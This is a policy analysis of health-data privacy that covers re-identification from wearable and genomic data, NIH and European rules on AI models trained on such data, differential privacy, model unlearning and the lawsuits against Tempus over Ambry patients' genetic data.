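In *Does deidentification of data from wearable devices give us a false sense of security?*, Chikwetu, Miao and colleagues (2023) reviewed 72 studies in which researchers recognised people from wearable sensor readings. The researchers typically identified 86–100% of people correctly, using recordings lasting from one second to five minutes.

In an earlier version of the review, Chikwetu and colleagues report that all but four of the studies had fewer than 100 people and that the largest had 421. Recognising one person among 34 takes about 5 bits of information, and one among 421 takes fewer than 9, while a database the size of UK Biobank would take 19. Chikwetu and colleagues accept that larger tests are needed, but they also cite a study of hospital heart recordings and medical records from about 40,000 patients, which reported an identification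 rate of 94.6%. That rate may not apply to wearables, because the hospital recordings had twelve leads and most watches record only one.

More recent papers cover particular signals. Nebeker, Samiei and Kumar (2026), in *Sharing digital health data responsibly*, highlight WristPrint, an experiment on wrist movement that Kumar helped to run. Wang, Khatibi and colleagues (2025), in *Linkage Attacks Expose Identity Risks in Public ECG Data Sharing*, and Rahmani (2024), in *ECG Unveiled*, tested whether people can be identified from electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. Hallaj and colleagues collected earlier results on pulse and glucose readings.

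| Signal | Correct identification | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One day of raw wrist movement | 96% | Nebeker and colleagues |
| Electrocardiogram, just over 100 people | 85% | Wang, Khatibi and colleagues |
| Electrocardiogram, 223 people | 82% | Rahmani |
| Optical pulse signal, six experiments | 56–97% | Hallaj and colleagues |
| Continuous glucose readings, one experiment | 87% | Hallaj and colleagues |

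The electrocardiogram study by Wang, Khatibi and colleagues is the most informative of these because it included strangers, people outside the group the model was meant to recognise. Most experiments test only members of that group, so the right answer is always among the model's options. In this study the model could also answer "unknown". It wrongly matched 15.6% of strangers to someone in the group and failed to recognise 12.8% of the group's members.

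At those error rates, most matches in a large database would be wrong. Suppose someone has labelled heart recordings of 100 people and searches 10,000 unnamed recordings, one from each of those 100 people and 9,900 from strangers. The model would flag at most 87 of the right people along with about 1,544 strangers, so roughly one flag in 19 would be correct. The method may do even worse in practice, because the researchers drew the labelled samples from the same datasets as the test samples. The model could therefore have learned quirks of a recording or a machine as well as features of the heart. A real searcher would probably have a recording made years earlier on another device.

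The risk of identifying people from movement data depends heavily on whether the data are raw. WristPrint used the rapid stream of readings from a motion sensor, which captures how a person's arm swings. All of Us never receives that stream from Fitbit, but UK Biobank's wrist sensors did record movement in detail, so the WristPrint result is more relevant to UK Biobank. *A multimodal dataset of real world mobility activities in Parkinson's disease* explains that University of Bristol researchers kept raw wrist readings out of their open dataset because sharing identifiable data would have broken the terms of the participants' consent.

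A custodian who shares only the numerical summaries that an AI model computes from each person's readings may still expose people to identification. The closest test of this used brain scans. *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI* (2026) reports that, on one of two datasets, researchers could match patients from the summaries of every model they tried, with success rates all above 89%. Nobody had trained the models to recognise people. A summary detailed enough to predict disease may also be detailed enough to distinguish patients, and the same could well be true of wearable data. But a brain's anatomy is much more stable than a person's sleep or step count, so we can't assume the 89% figure applies to wearables.

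The question matters more in practice as wearable data are shared more widely. In July 2026, Schuetz, Bai and colleagues announced in *OpenMHC* the release of de-identified, minute-by-minute phone and watch data from 11,894 people, along with the weights of models trained on such data. Qualified researchers can download the data after accepting an online agreement. The volunteers had at least chosen to share their data this widely, since the study let them limit sharing to Stanford University, and the researchers withheld the data of about 5,000 others.

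### What joining the data adds

Few studies have directly measured how much joining a genome, wearable readings and a medical record adds to the risk of identification. AMIA, an American association of health informatics specialists, told NIH in its *Response to RFI NOT-OD-26-023* (2026) that risk increasingly depends on context and linkage, particularly where databases combine genomic, clinical and imaging data, but it gave no figures. Chikwetu and colleagues left combined sensors out of their review because they had found no case in which combining sensors identified people after single sensors had failed.

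The best figures still come from combining genomes with a few ordinary facts, as when the number of possible matches fell from 60,000 men to 12. Bits of identifying information from different sources add up only if the sources are independent. Recorded sex usually adds nothing because the genome already reveals it. Similarly, a year of step counts cannot make someone more unique if 30 variants already distinguish them from everyone else.

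Joining data does give a searcher more ways in. Suppose the chance that someone holds a named source matching a person's genome is 5%, and that the chances for their wearable readings and medical record are 2% and 3%. If the three are independent, the chance that at least one matches is

1 − 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.97 ≈ 9.7%

The percentages are invented, but whatever the real figures are, a person is at least as easy to identify from the joined record as from its most identifiable part, and a match on any part reveals the genome, the wearable data and the medical record. An app company that recognised its own customer's step counts could read that customer's psychiatric history and genetic risks. This is a stronger reason for caution about pooling than any claim that AI can identify people by their heartbeats.

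### Risk outside the laboratory

Defenders of data sharing argue that these experiments exaggerate the danger because they begin with a labelled sample of the right person. The overall risk has three parts:

risk = P(someone has the data and a named source) × P(they try) × P(they succeed)

Laboratory studies mostly measure how often an attempt to identify someone succeeds. If a method succeeds 90% of the time, but only one person in 100 is exposed to someone with the necessary data and only one in 100 of those holders tries, the risk is 0.009%, or 45 people in a database of 500,000. In practice the harm would probably come in clusters, because someone who identified one record could go on to try thousands more.

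Few attacks have been documented. Most known identifications were made by researchers demonstrating the risk, as when one found a Massachusetts governor's record in state employees' insurance data, or by police trying to identify suspects and bodies. Hallaj and colleagues consider identification by outsiders unlikely. They run an open data project, which gives them both experience of the problem and an interest in that view. But the lack of reported attacks is only moderate evidence that attacks are rare, since an insurer or data broker that matched records would have no reason to announce it.

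Nebeker and colleagues go too far in the other direction when they write that almost any data can be re-identified "once linked with external sources". This is nearly circular, because re-identification means linking a record to a source with a name. They are more persuasive about enforcement. They say most data agreements have no process for enforcing the expectation that researchers won't try to identify people, and that the penalties mainly threaten NIH funding, which does little to deter people who have none.

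Controls can still reduce the first two parts of the risk. At All of Us, someone trying to identify a participant would have to break the rules while being watched, though the UK Biobank listings show that such controls can fail. Blurring dates or releasing daily totals instead of raw signals reduces the third part, but makes the data somewhat less useful for research.

Closing the data off has drawbacks for patients too. *LLM research on public biosignals data is needed to protect patients* (Anibal, Gunkel and colleagues, 2026) cites independent researchers who used UK Biobank data to check how well AI can estimate age from a pulse signal. The estimates were barely better than guessing the average age, and far less accurate than Apple had reported on its own private data. Outsiders could not have run that check without access to comparable data. Anibal and colleagues also accept that people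 with rare diseases may be easier to identify, so some datasets may not be suitable for public release.

The evidence does not justify treating all de-identified data alike. A whole genome can still be identified after the name is removed, at least for many people of European descent, so a rule that waives consent because the name is gone is mistaken. Raw movement and heart signals can be used to tell people apart in small groups, which is enough to justify controlled access, but nobody has shown that they can be used to reliably identify a stranger among millions. The main danger with daily step totals is that a company already holding the same readings under a customer's name could match the two records. All of Us describes the chance of identification as very small, which is fair while its controls work. That description would not be fair for a genome posted openly online, because the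 chance grows with every relative who takes a DNA test.

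## NIH treats models trained on genomic data as derived data

On 28 March 2025, NIH issued *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications*, which covers generative AI models. These models produce new material resembling their training data, such as text, images or DNA sequences, and might reproduce the genomic records they were trained on. If researchers train one on human genomic data from NIH's controlled-access databases, the model and its weights count as "Data Derivatives".

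To get genomic data from NIH, researchers must sign a Data Use Certification. It forbids them to share the data, or anything derived from them, with people NIH has not approved, and requires them to destroy both when the project ends. Because NIH treats trained models as derived data, the same terms apply to a trained model's weights.

| What a researcher wants to do | NIH's rule |
|---|---|
| Train a generative model on the data | Allowed if NIH has approved that use |
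| Share the model | Only with collaborators who are also approved users |
| Keep the model after the project closes | Not allowed, though the researcher may ask to renew the project |
| Paste the data into a public AI tool | Not allowed |

The notice is loosely drafted. In one sentence NIH appears to treat training itself as a breach of the contract, but a paragraph later it lets approved users continue training. The second passage is more specific and probably the one to follow. NIH also doesn't define "generative". The logistic regression that joined Fitbit data to medical records is clearly not generative, but Google's heart network is harder to classify because it is trained to reconstruct the waveforms it receives. A similar network trained on NIH data might or might not count as generative.

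The notice gives NIH control of these models. Participants do not decide who may use a model, although they benefit if the rule stops copies of their data from spreading inside one. A contract also binds only the people who sign it, so it would do little to stop a stranger from using leaked weights found online.

### From a temporary pause to a draft policy

Two months later NIH described the restriction as a temporary pause and asked for advice on replacing it. In its *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025), NIH asked how likely models were to leak genomic data and which techniques would prevent leaks. Of the five examples of relevant research it gave, three were about language models and two were about privacy techniques in medicine generally, so NIH was acting mostly on evidence from other kinds of model. The comment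 period closed on 16 July 2025, and NIH has since released the comments, according to its *Previously Released Compiled Public Comments*. NIH does not seem to have issued the guidance it promised.

That December, NIH (2025) proposed a broader data policy in the Federal Register. The draft would require NIH-funded researchers to protect eleven types of human data through controlled access. The list includes genomic data and three related kinds of molecular data, individual clinical trial data, financial data, and images of the face or head. It does not name wearables, but four of its categories cover much of what they record.

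| Protected type | Wearable data it would cover |
|---|---|
| Personal health data | Vital signs, bodily functions and logs of exercise |
| Precise geolocation data | Locations accurate to within 1,000 metres |
| Biometric identifiers | A person's gait, if a system uses it to recognise people |
| Covered personal identifiers | A device's hardware number, when linked to other sensitive data |

Heart rate is a vital sign, and a daily step count is arguably an exercise log. Under the draft, researchers could share such data openly only if participants had explicitly agreed to open release and the institution judged the risk very low, or if federal law or an international agreement allowed it. A website that only asked users to register would not count as controlled access.

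The draft would also tighten the consent rules for sharing genomic data. Researchers could share data from samples collected after 2015 only if the person, or someone entitled to decide for them, had actively agreed to research use and sharing. An opt-out would not be enough. This goes further than the Common Rule, because researchers would need consent even after a laboratory had removed the names.

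NIH did not mention AI models in the draft, but it did include research that derives data from human data, which could be read to cover model weights. The draft also covers imputation servers, which raise a similar problem. These servers compare a DNA test result with a panel of reference genomes to fill in variants the test did not read. Outsiders send in a file and get back a completed one, without seeing the panel. NIH already allows this in limited cases, with encrypted results and deletion after seven days, and it asked whether approved users should be allowed to run such servers. These users would have to protect the panel against attacks, and the server would have to be federally funded or operated. NIH could let outsiders query a trained model on similar terms.

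### What the research community answered

NIH's *Compiled Public Comments on the Request for Information* contains 142 responses. Most of the named respondents are researchers, universities and scientific societies, and only a few are patient groups. These respondents know the burden of compliance well, but their comments are a poor guide to what participants want.

The Broad Institute, a genomics research centre in Massachusetts, supported more control in principle. It argued that AI had made re-identification easier and that binding agreements were the right response. But it said the delay in NIH's separate AI policy "effectively prevents" researchers from making the best use of the data, and it urged NIH to publish the policy immediately. The complaint is somewhat overstated, since approved users may still train models, but a team deciding whether to spend a year on one needs to know if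 it will have to delete the result.

The Association of American Medical Colleges objected to covering derived datasets that posed little or no risk and wanted NIH to include them only where it had identified a specific danger. It also warned that poorer institutions might have to stop studies because they couldn't afford to meet the security standards. FABBS, a federation of behavioural and brain science societies, objected that the draft treated a person's height and weight like their home address and didn't distinguish identified from de-identified data. AMIA (2026) asked NIH to support reproducible AI development inside controlled systems.

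By late November 2026 NIH had not finalised the draft, and Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of policy changes, still described the proposals as under consideration. Researchers who build generative models from NIH's controlled genomes therefore still had no settled rule for keeping them. Meanwhile, NIH was promoting AI in biology. In October NIH (2026) announced work with the Department of Energy and Biohub, a research organisation, on data for models that predict how cells respond to disease and treatment.

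### Why the Justice Department's data rule matters

FABBS traced much of what it disliked in the draft to a national security rule. Since 8 April 2025, the Justice Department has restricted bulk transfers of Americans' sensitive personal data to "countries of concern", which include China, Russia and Iran, and to people and companies tied to them. The rule covers human genomic data on more than 100 Americans and personal health data on more than 10,000, even if the data are de-identified or encrypted. A hospital can therefore be forbidden to sell de-identified genomes to a Chinese company even though HIPAA no longer protects them.

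One of the department's published examples is a chatbot that can reproduce the bulk health data used to train it. In the department's view, a company that knowingly licenses such a chatbot to a covered buyer is giving the buyer access to the data. This test depends on what the model can reveal, whereas NIH's notice applies to every generative model trained on the relevant genomes.

The rule largely exempts work under federal grants, but NIH has imposed similar restrictions of its own. In April 2025 it barred institutions in countries of concern from its controlled-access repositories. That September, NIH (2025) set security standards for the repositories that it said were consistent with the executive order behind the rule. The December draft takes most of its data types and definitions from the rule but leaves out the size thresholds, so exercise logs from a study of 50 people would need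 controlled access too. FABBS has a good case, because a list designed to stop a foreign government from assembling files on millions of Americans is poorly suited to protecting 50 volunteers in a sleep study.

### What All of Us allows out

The All of Us Research Program applies a stricter rule than the NIH notice, banning the export of any model trained on participant-level data, generative or not. It cites the notice as its reason for restricting generative models trained on genomes, and says officials are still working out the limits for models trained on other sensitive data. Researchers may export a model trained only on summary data if the data comply with the programme's limit on small counts. They can share other models with approved colleagues in community workspaces inside the programme's system.

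The export ban is in tension with the programme's decision to claim no intellectual property in products, which it recommends that researchers make widely available. A company that trains a neural network may own the invention but be unable to take the working model to a hospital, while a company that discovers a drug target can take the finding with it.

The boundary is also not sharp. When the depression researchers reported how much extra risk went with irregular sleep, they published a number from a model fitted to individual records. A regression can consist of a dozen such numbers, and few people would regard a table of them as a release of participants' data. A neural network may have millions of weights, which gives it far more capacity to store information about one person. The number of weights relative to the number of participants is a better indicator of the privacy risk than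 the use of individual records in training, although even a small model can reveal something about an unusual person.

### How a model gives away its training data

Memorisation is the more obvious kind of leak. Training rewards a model for predicting its examples correctly, and if an example is rare or appears many times, the easiest way to predict it may be to store it. Someone can extract the stored example by prompting the model with the beginning of a record, or by asking for many outputs. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, whose 2023 work on language models was among NIH's five examples, extracted more than 10,000 passages of training text from ChatGPT for about $200.

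Health models can also memorise their training data. In *Unconditional latent diffusion models memorize patient imaging data* (2025), Dar, Seyfarth and colleagues trained image generators on medical scans and used a second model to look for copies in the output. They judged that the generators had memorised about 37% of the patients' images, and that about 69% of the synthetic images were copies. The generators were supposed to make artificial patient images that researchers could share freely, but the results show that synthetic images don't guarantee privacy. The rates don't predict what a model trained on half a million genomes would do, because they depend on how similar two scans must be to count as a copy, and the training sets were much smaller than a national database.

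*An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni et al., 2025) presents tests that separate ordinary prediction from harmful recall in models trained on medical records. A model that suggests diabetes when given a prescription for metformin, a common diabetes drug, has learned a general medical association. But if it produces a patient's unrelated psychiatric diagnosis from a few of their laboratory results, it may have memorized that patient's record. The tests also account for how much an attacker must already know, because a leak that requires a dozen exact laboratory values threatens few people.

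Membership inference reveals less, only whether a record the attacker already has was in the training data. Models tend to make more confident predictions on examples they were trained on, so the attacker runs the record through the model and checks whether its prediction is unusually confident. The DNA-pool test from 2008 uses the same idea with a table of variant frequencies instead of a model. Learning that someone was in the training data reveals their diagnosis if the model was built only from patients with schizophrenia, but it reveals little if it shows only that they took part in All of Us.

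Genomes could be unusually prone to both problems because everyone carries some very rare variants. But people share much of their genomes, and a model can often fill in a missing stretch correctly from general patterns, as an imputation server does. To show that a model has memorized its training data, a tester therefore has to show that it does better on people in that data than on similar people outside it.

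### A limit on what one person can change

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much a model can depend on any one person. Let D be a dataset and D′ the same dataset with one person removed. The training method M includes random noise, so the same data can produce many possible models. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S)

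and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. The Greek letter ε (epsilon) measures the privacy loss. At ε = 0 nobody's data affect the result, so the model learns nothing. At ε = 1, e^ε is about 2.72, and no result can be more than 2.72 times as likely with a person's data as without them.

Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that a particular woman's record was in the training data. The odds are 1 to 1, and studying the model can raise them to at most 2.72 to 1:

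2.72 ÷ (2.72 + 1) ≈ 73%

If an attacker starts out thinking there is a 1% chance that someone is in the dataset, the attack can raise that estimate to at most about 2.7%. The formula also limits attacks on many people at once, so a test that wrongly flags 1% of outsiders can correctly flag at most 2.7% of participants, whatever its design. The limit holds even if the attacker has the weights and knows everyone else in the dataset, which testing against known attacks can't guarantee.

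To achieve this, developers cap how far one person's data can move the weights at each training step, then add noise. Each step uses up some of the permitted ε. For neural networks, developers usually accept a slightly weaker guarantee that allows a tiny chance of failure.

The noise reduces accuracy, most of all for small groups. Publishing a count at ε = 1 requires noise that averages about one person. An error of one person hardly matters in a count of 20,000, but it is a 5% error in a count of 20. Similarly, capping each person's influence on training makes it hard for a model to learn from a few people with a rare disease or an underrepresented ancestry. Developers often choose a larger ε to recover accuracy. At ε = 8 the permitted ratio is nearly 3,000, which is a very weak guarantee, even if known attacks fall far short of that limit.

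Differential privacy's protection is weaker still for families, because the limit for one person, ε, is multiplied by the number of members who take part. If four members of a family take part at ε = 1, the family's limit is ε = 4, and an attacker could in principle go from 50% to 98% certainty that they were included. Differential privacy also doesn't stop a model from making predictions about people. If the model learns that irregular sleep and a high genetic score go with depression, anyone with access can apply that to a person who never took part. Differential privacy protects participants from being exposed as such, but it doesn't establish whether they agreed to help build a tool for forecasting depression.

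### Judging a model by what it reveals

The terms of OpenMHC, the release of phone and watch data from nearly 12,000 volunteers, target the actual harm more closely than the NIH notice does. They permit generative models if nobody can recover the data from them. A researcher can therefore keep a model that has memorised none of the data, whereas the NIH notice forbids keeping it once a project closes.

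It is hard to prove that training data can't be recovered from a model. A developer can report that several attacks failed, but a better attack may appear next year, when the weights are already on thousands of computers. A strict reading of "no data can be recovered" would require something like differential privacy with a small ε, while under a loose reading the developer's word would be enough. OpenMHC's data contain no genomes and come from people who chose wide sharing, so a looser rule is easier to defend there than at NIH.

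The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, set out a fuller test in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024. Under this test, a model counts as anonymous if two risks are insignificant: that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training set directly from the model, and that a user could obtain such data through queries, deliberately or by accident. The Board rejected the idea that storing only weights automatically makes a model anonymous. The developer must consider every means that anyone is reasonably likely to use to obtain the data, and keep records showing how it designed and tested the model.

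| Rule | When a model counts as people's data | Who has to show what |
|---|---|---|
| NIH notice | Always, if it is generative and trained on controlled-access genomes | Nobody, because the rule is automatic |
| OpenMHC agreement | When someone could recover data from it | The user must keep to the condition |
| European opinion | Unless the risk of obtaining personal data is insignificant | The developer must document it |

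The European test has larger legal consequences. If a model is anonymous, the GDPR no longer applies to its use, even if the developer collected the training data illegally. A regulator can still punish the illegal collection. If the model isn't anonymous, everyone who runs it is handling personal data and needs a legal ground. For health and genetic data, the developer would also have to satisfy Article 9, which the Board's opinion doesn't cover. The European approach fits the risk better than NIH's, but it gives companies a reason to test their models less rigorously. NIH's rule is crude, but a research office can apply it without hiring a specialist in attacks on neural networks, which is a great advantage.

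### When one participant withdraws

Suppose a team trains a model on data from the roughly 27,000 All of Us volunteers who supplied every kind, and one of them then withdraws. At a minimum, the programme can exclude her from future studies, which is easy but leaves the model's existing weights unchanged. The same limit applies across NIH's databases. Under the Genomic Data Sharing Policy (NIH, 2014), an institution can have a withdrawn participant's data removed from a repository, but NIH can't retrieve data it has already distributed.

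Retraining from scratch without her data gives the strongest guarantee, provided that the team destroys the old model and every copy. It also costs as much as the original training. If that were $100,000, retraining separately for each of the 158 people whose withdrawals UK Biobank confirmed after the Xianyu listings would cost $15.8 million. Retraining once after all 158 had withdrawn would cost $100,000, but the first person's data would stay in the model until the last person had withdrawn.

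A team can plan for withdrawals by dividing the volunteers into 20 groups, training a smaller model on each and averaging their predictions. When a volunteer leaves, the team retrains only that group's model, which takes about a twentieth of the computation. The saving shrinks as more people leave, because 20 withdrawals spread at random would affect about 13 of the 20 groups. Splitting the data also makes rare diseases harder to model. A disease found in one person in 1,000 would have about 27 cases in the whole dataset but only one or two in each group, too few for any of the smaller models to learn much.

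Machine unlearning usually means adjusting the finished weights in a way meant to cancel what the model learned from her. The team might briefly train the model to do worse on her record while keeping its performance on everyone else's. This can take a tiny fraction of the original computing, but for large neural networks there is generally no proof that it removes her influence. Even if the team's tests no longer recover her record from the model, other tests might. Someone who kept the old version could also compare it with the new one, and the difference might identify her.

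| Response | Cost | What she can rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude her from future studies | Almost none | No new study uses her data; the old model stays the same |
| Retrain from the beginning | The full cost of training | The new model owes nothing to her data |
| Retrain her group's model | About a twentieth, for one withdrawal | The same, but the model may be less accurate |
| Adjust the weights | Usually small | The model passes the tests that the team chose |
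| Train with differential privacy at the start | Lower accuracy for everyone | The model barely depended on her |

The last of these has to happen before she leaves, and whether it satisfies her depends on why she is leaving. If she fears exposure, a model that would have been nearly the same without her protects her well, arguably better than unlearning. If she objects to a drug company profiting from her body, she wants no part in the model, however small her contribution, and only retraining it without her data achieves that. Programmes could reasonably refuse to promise retraining for every model, but they should say so on the joining form, which All of Us does not yet do.

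NIH's rule on closing projects helps her indirectly. Researchers must delete a generative model when its project ends, and a new project would start from data that no longer include her. But renewals can postpone the deletion, and NIH has told researchers they may request them for this purpose.

### Orders to delete a model

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has gone further when companies obtained data wrongly, making several of them delete their models as well as the data. Everalbum ran a photo storage app and used customers' pictures to develop face recognition. The FTC alleged that it had misled users about the feature and kept the photos of people who closed their accounts. Under a 2021 settlement, Everalbum had to delete the photos and the algorithms it had built with them.

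A 2022 case involved data closer to what wearables collect. WW, formerly Weight Watchers, offered a weight-loss app called Kurbo to children as young as eight, who recorded their food, activity and weight. The FTC alleged that WW had collected this information without properly notifying parents or getting their consent. WW paid $1.5 million and agreed to destroy the data and any models or algorithms derived from them.

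Such orders remove the main reason for taking data first and paying a fine later. They don't require anyone to show that the model memorised a particular child's data or to make it unlearn that data, both of which are difficult. But they are a remedy for unlawful collection, so a volunteer who changes her mind about a lawful study can't demand one. They also work best against a company that has kept its model private. If it has published the weights or trained another model on the outputs, a regulator may be unable to find everything derived from the original data.

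European authorities may be able to do the same. The Board's opinion lists erasing a model among the measures a national regulator could order after unlawful training, if lesser steps would not be enough.

### What the restrictions cost science

The most serious scientific drawback of NIH's rule is that it makes results harder to check. If a team publishes a result from a generative model and deletes the model when the project closes, nobody can later examine that model for errors or bias. Another group can repeat the training, but it has to pay for the computing again and will get a somewhat different model because training involves random choices. The failure to reproduce Apple's accuracy on outside pulse data suggested that independent testing matters in this field. Community workspaces inside All of Us partly meet this need, but only for approved users and only while the workspace exists.

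Patients also lose out, because a hospital can't run a model that has to stay inside NIH's or All of Us's computers. A tool that predicted heart failure well might never reach a clinic. The loss is smaller for polygenic scores, which researchers can often build from summary statistics and export. The restriction mainly affects large models that learn from genomes, wearable data and records together, which also have the most capacity to memorise training data.

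Because participants can't undo a leak and researchers can usually recover from a delay, a pause was justified in March 2025, when NIH had little evidence about genomic models. That justification weakens the longer the pause lasts without producing evidence. To avoid another ten-year wait like the one over its summary tables, NIH could sort models by risk. It could allow the release of regressions with a few dozen coefficients after a routine check, and of larger predictive models if their developers trained them with a small ε or outside testers had attacked them without success. It could keep generative models trained on whole genomes on its own servers and let hospitals send in queries, much as researchers already do with imputation. Queries can leak data too, but NIH could limit them, log them and switch the server off, none of which is possible once someone has downloaded the weights.

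## Tempus, Ambry and patients' genetic tests used to train AI

NIH can restrict models trained on its genomes because researchers sign a contract to get the data, but a company that buys a testing laboratory may gain control of patients' results without signing anything with them. In February 2025 Tempus AI, a Chicago company that sells medical tests and licenses health data, paid $600 million for Ambry Genetics, a laboratory that tests for inherited risks of cancer, heart disease and other conditions. A year later, patients began suing Tempus. They allege that it used their genetic data to train AI models and licensed the data to drug companies, both without their consent. No court appears to have ruled on these claims.

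### The lawsuits

Goldberg (2026), in *Two lawsuits vs. Tempus raise questions about privacy of germline data*, reported that the first two suits were filed in federal court in Chicago within days of each other. The law firm Alston & Bird identifies two main questions in the one filed on 13 February: whether the buyer of a company may see that company's genetic data without new written permission from patients, and whether anyone can meaningfully de-identify such data.

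On 30 March three more patients filed *Barone v. Tempus AI, Inc* (2026), in which they also accuse the drug company AstraZeneca of helping Tempus break the law. A complaint filed on 15 April makes 21 claims, including negligence, breach of contract and invasion of privacy. The HIPAA Journal's *Healthcare AI Firm Sued Over Alleged Unlawful Disclosures of Genetic Data* describes it as the consolidated complaint, but the law firm Proskauer tracks the litigation through *Kreutter v. Tempus AI*, in which the plaintiffs filed a new complaint in June. The latest step seems to be an amended consolidated complaint against both Tempus and Ambry, which the plaintiffs filed on 24 August, according to *Ambry Genetics Data Privacy Lawsuit (Tempus AI Lawsuit)* (2026), a page by Gibbs Mura, one of the plaintiffs' law firms.

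### From a doctor's order to an AI model

The patients took Ambry's tests for medical reasons. Lauren Barone's doctor sent her for one in autumn 2023. Stephanie Bianco had hers that November, while pregnant. She is also suing on behalf of her child, whose genetic information she says Ambry collected before birth. Volunteers lose little by turning down a research programme, but a patient who refuses a test to keep her DNA out of a database may miss a warning about cancer.

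The plaintiffs in *Barone v. Tempus AI, Inc.* quote the companies' own notices, announcements and stock market filings to trace what happened to the data.

| Step | What the companies have disclosed | What they told patients |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Ambry analyses blood or saliva that a patient gives on a doctor's order | Ambry would keep health information confidential, and would get written permission for uses outside its notice unless the law allowed them |
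| Sale | Tempus bought all of Ambry's shares, under an agreement that mentions the transfer of "Sensitive Data" | Nothing, the plaintiffs allege |
| Database | In October 2025 Tempus said its cancer dataset now included about 3 million sequences from hereditary cancer testing | Nothing, the plaintiffs allege |
| Licence | Tempus licenses linked medical records, molecular data and scans to drug companies | Both companies say they share only de-identified data |
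| Model | Tempus agreed to build a cancer model with AstraZeneca and Pathos, a drug developer, with a copy for each | Nothing, the plaintiffs allege |

The two Ambry privacy notices that the plaintiffs quote date from September 2024 and March 2025, after all the tests for which the plaintiffs give dates. Earlier versions may have said much the same, but the plaintiffs will need to show which version was in force when they gave their samples. The exception for uses that the law allows is very broad and covers selling de-identified records, so Ambry could sell them without breaking its promise, though few patients would expect that from reading it.

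In November 2024, before the sale of Ambry went through, Tempus's chief financial officer told investors that the company could fold Ambry into its large data business. Tempus later said that Ambry sequences about 400,000 patients a year and that Tempus would use the data to add to what it offered customers.

The public evidence that Tempus used Ambry's data is strongest for the database, because Tempus announced that it had added the sequences. The evidence is much weaker for the AstraZeneca foundation model, a large model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Tempus announced the three-year, $200 million agreement for that model in April 2025, less than three months after it bought Ambry. The plaintiffs infer, partly from this timing, that Ambry's data went into the model. But AstraZeneca had worked with Tempus since 2021, and Tempus already had a large data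 library of its own. If the case reaches the exchange of documents, Tempus's training records should show whether Ambry's data was used.

The HIPAA Journal reports an allegation in the lawsuits that Tempus disclosed the data in deals totalling $1.1 billion. That figure matches the remaining value of all Tempus's data contracts at the end of 2025, so it does not measure what Tempus earned from Ambry patients' data.

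There is a good medical argument for pooling clinical tests. A laboratory works out whether a rare variant is dangerous partly by comparing everyone it has found to have it, so each patient benefits from earlier patients' results. Many patients would probably accept that use if someone explained it. They may be less willing to let a drug company receive its own copy of a model trained on their DNA. Tempus's founder has said that ownership of healthcare data "is with the patient and no one can ever take that away", a remark the plaintiffs now quote against the company. But Tempus decides who may license its database, and patients have no say in the price or the purpose.

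### What the Illinois act requires

Most of the legal argument concerns Illinois's *Genetic Information Privacy Act*, in force since 1998. The act makes genetic test results confidential and bars anyone from disclosing them in a way that could identify the patient, except to the patient and people the patient has authorised in writing. Recipients may not pass results on unless the act allows it.

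The act has several exceptions that could help Tempus:

- Healthcare organisations may use or disclose genetic information without consent for treatment, payment and their own "health care operations".
- They may create, use and disclose de-identified information if they follow HIPAA's rules.
- Genetic information may go to researchers under HIPAA's conditions, which can include an ethics board's waiver of consent.
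- Results showing that someone already has a disease are not confidential under the act, even if the person has no symptoms yet.

The last exception could leave some of Ambry's patients unprotected. A healthy woman who learned she had a high inherited risk of breast cancer would still be protected, but a child whose test confirmed a rare disease might not be.

Patients can sue without waiting for a regulator. For each violation, a patient who wins may recover $2,500 if the company was negligent, or $15,000 if it acted intentionally or recklessly. If the patient's actual losses were higher, those replace the fixed sum. Suppose a court found one violation for each of 10,000 patients:

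negligent: 10,000 × $2,500 = $25 million

intentional or reckless: 10,000 × $15,000 = $150 million

If the court counted the transfer to Tempus and licences to ten drug companies as separate violations, there would be 11 for each patient, and the totals would rise to $275 million and $1.65 billion. The number of patients is just as uncertain. The plaintiffs in *Barone* want to bring the Illinois claim for people across the country, but a court may limit it to those with a closer connection to the state. Three million violations at the lower rate would come to $7.5 billion, more than twelve times what Tempus paid for Ambry.

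A payment on that scale is unlikely, because class actions usually settle for far less. Ambry settled one for $12.25 million, or about $53 a patient before legal costs, after hackers stole data on 232,772 patients in 2020. Still, the possibility of a ruinous award gives Tempus a strong reason to settle, and a settlement would leave the legal questions unanswered.

Courts are still deciding what the act covers. Bloomberg Law's *Nebula Genomics User Can Proceed With Genetic Privacy Lawsuit* (2026) reports that a federal judge let a customer sue a testing company over online trackers that allegedly sent her genetic information to Microsoft, Google and Meta. Law360's *Parties Clash Over Scope Of GIPA In DNA Test-Taker's Suit* describes another company's argument that the act protects only test results and doesn't stop it from revealing who took a test.

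### Whether selling a company discloses its data

The leading decision on corporate acquisitions concerns the genealogy company Ancestry, which the investment firm Blackstone bought in December 2020 for a reported $4.7 billion. Two customers sued Blackstone, arguing that by buying Ancestry it had compelled the company to disclose their genetic information. The trial judge dismissed the case, and the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal.

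Scudder (2023), in *Carolyn Bridges v. Blackstone, Inc*, wrote for the court that an ordinary acquisition, without further allegations, doesn't amount to compelled disclosure, because a share purchase shows only that the company has a new owner. Blackstone's possible interest in the genetic data made no difference, since a motive for buying data doesn't show that anyone disclosed them. The customers also identified no term in the deal that required a prohibited disclosure. Scudder left open whether the act ever applies to a company that receives data rather than discloses them.

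Tempus also bought shares, so the decision helps it considerably. A laboratory can change owners while its files stay on the same computers, open to the same staff. If every such sale needed written permission from each past patient, a laboratory with millions of records could hardly be sold, even to a buyer with no interest in the data. Tempus can also cite the exception for health care operations. HIPAA's definition of these operations, which the Illinois act adopts, includes selling a healthcare organisation to another that HIPAA covers and the checks the buyer makes beforehand.

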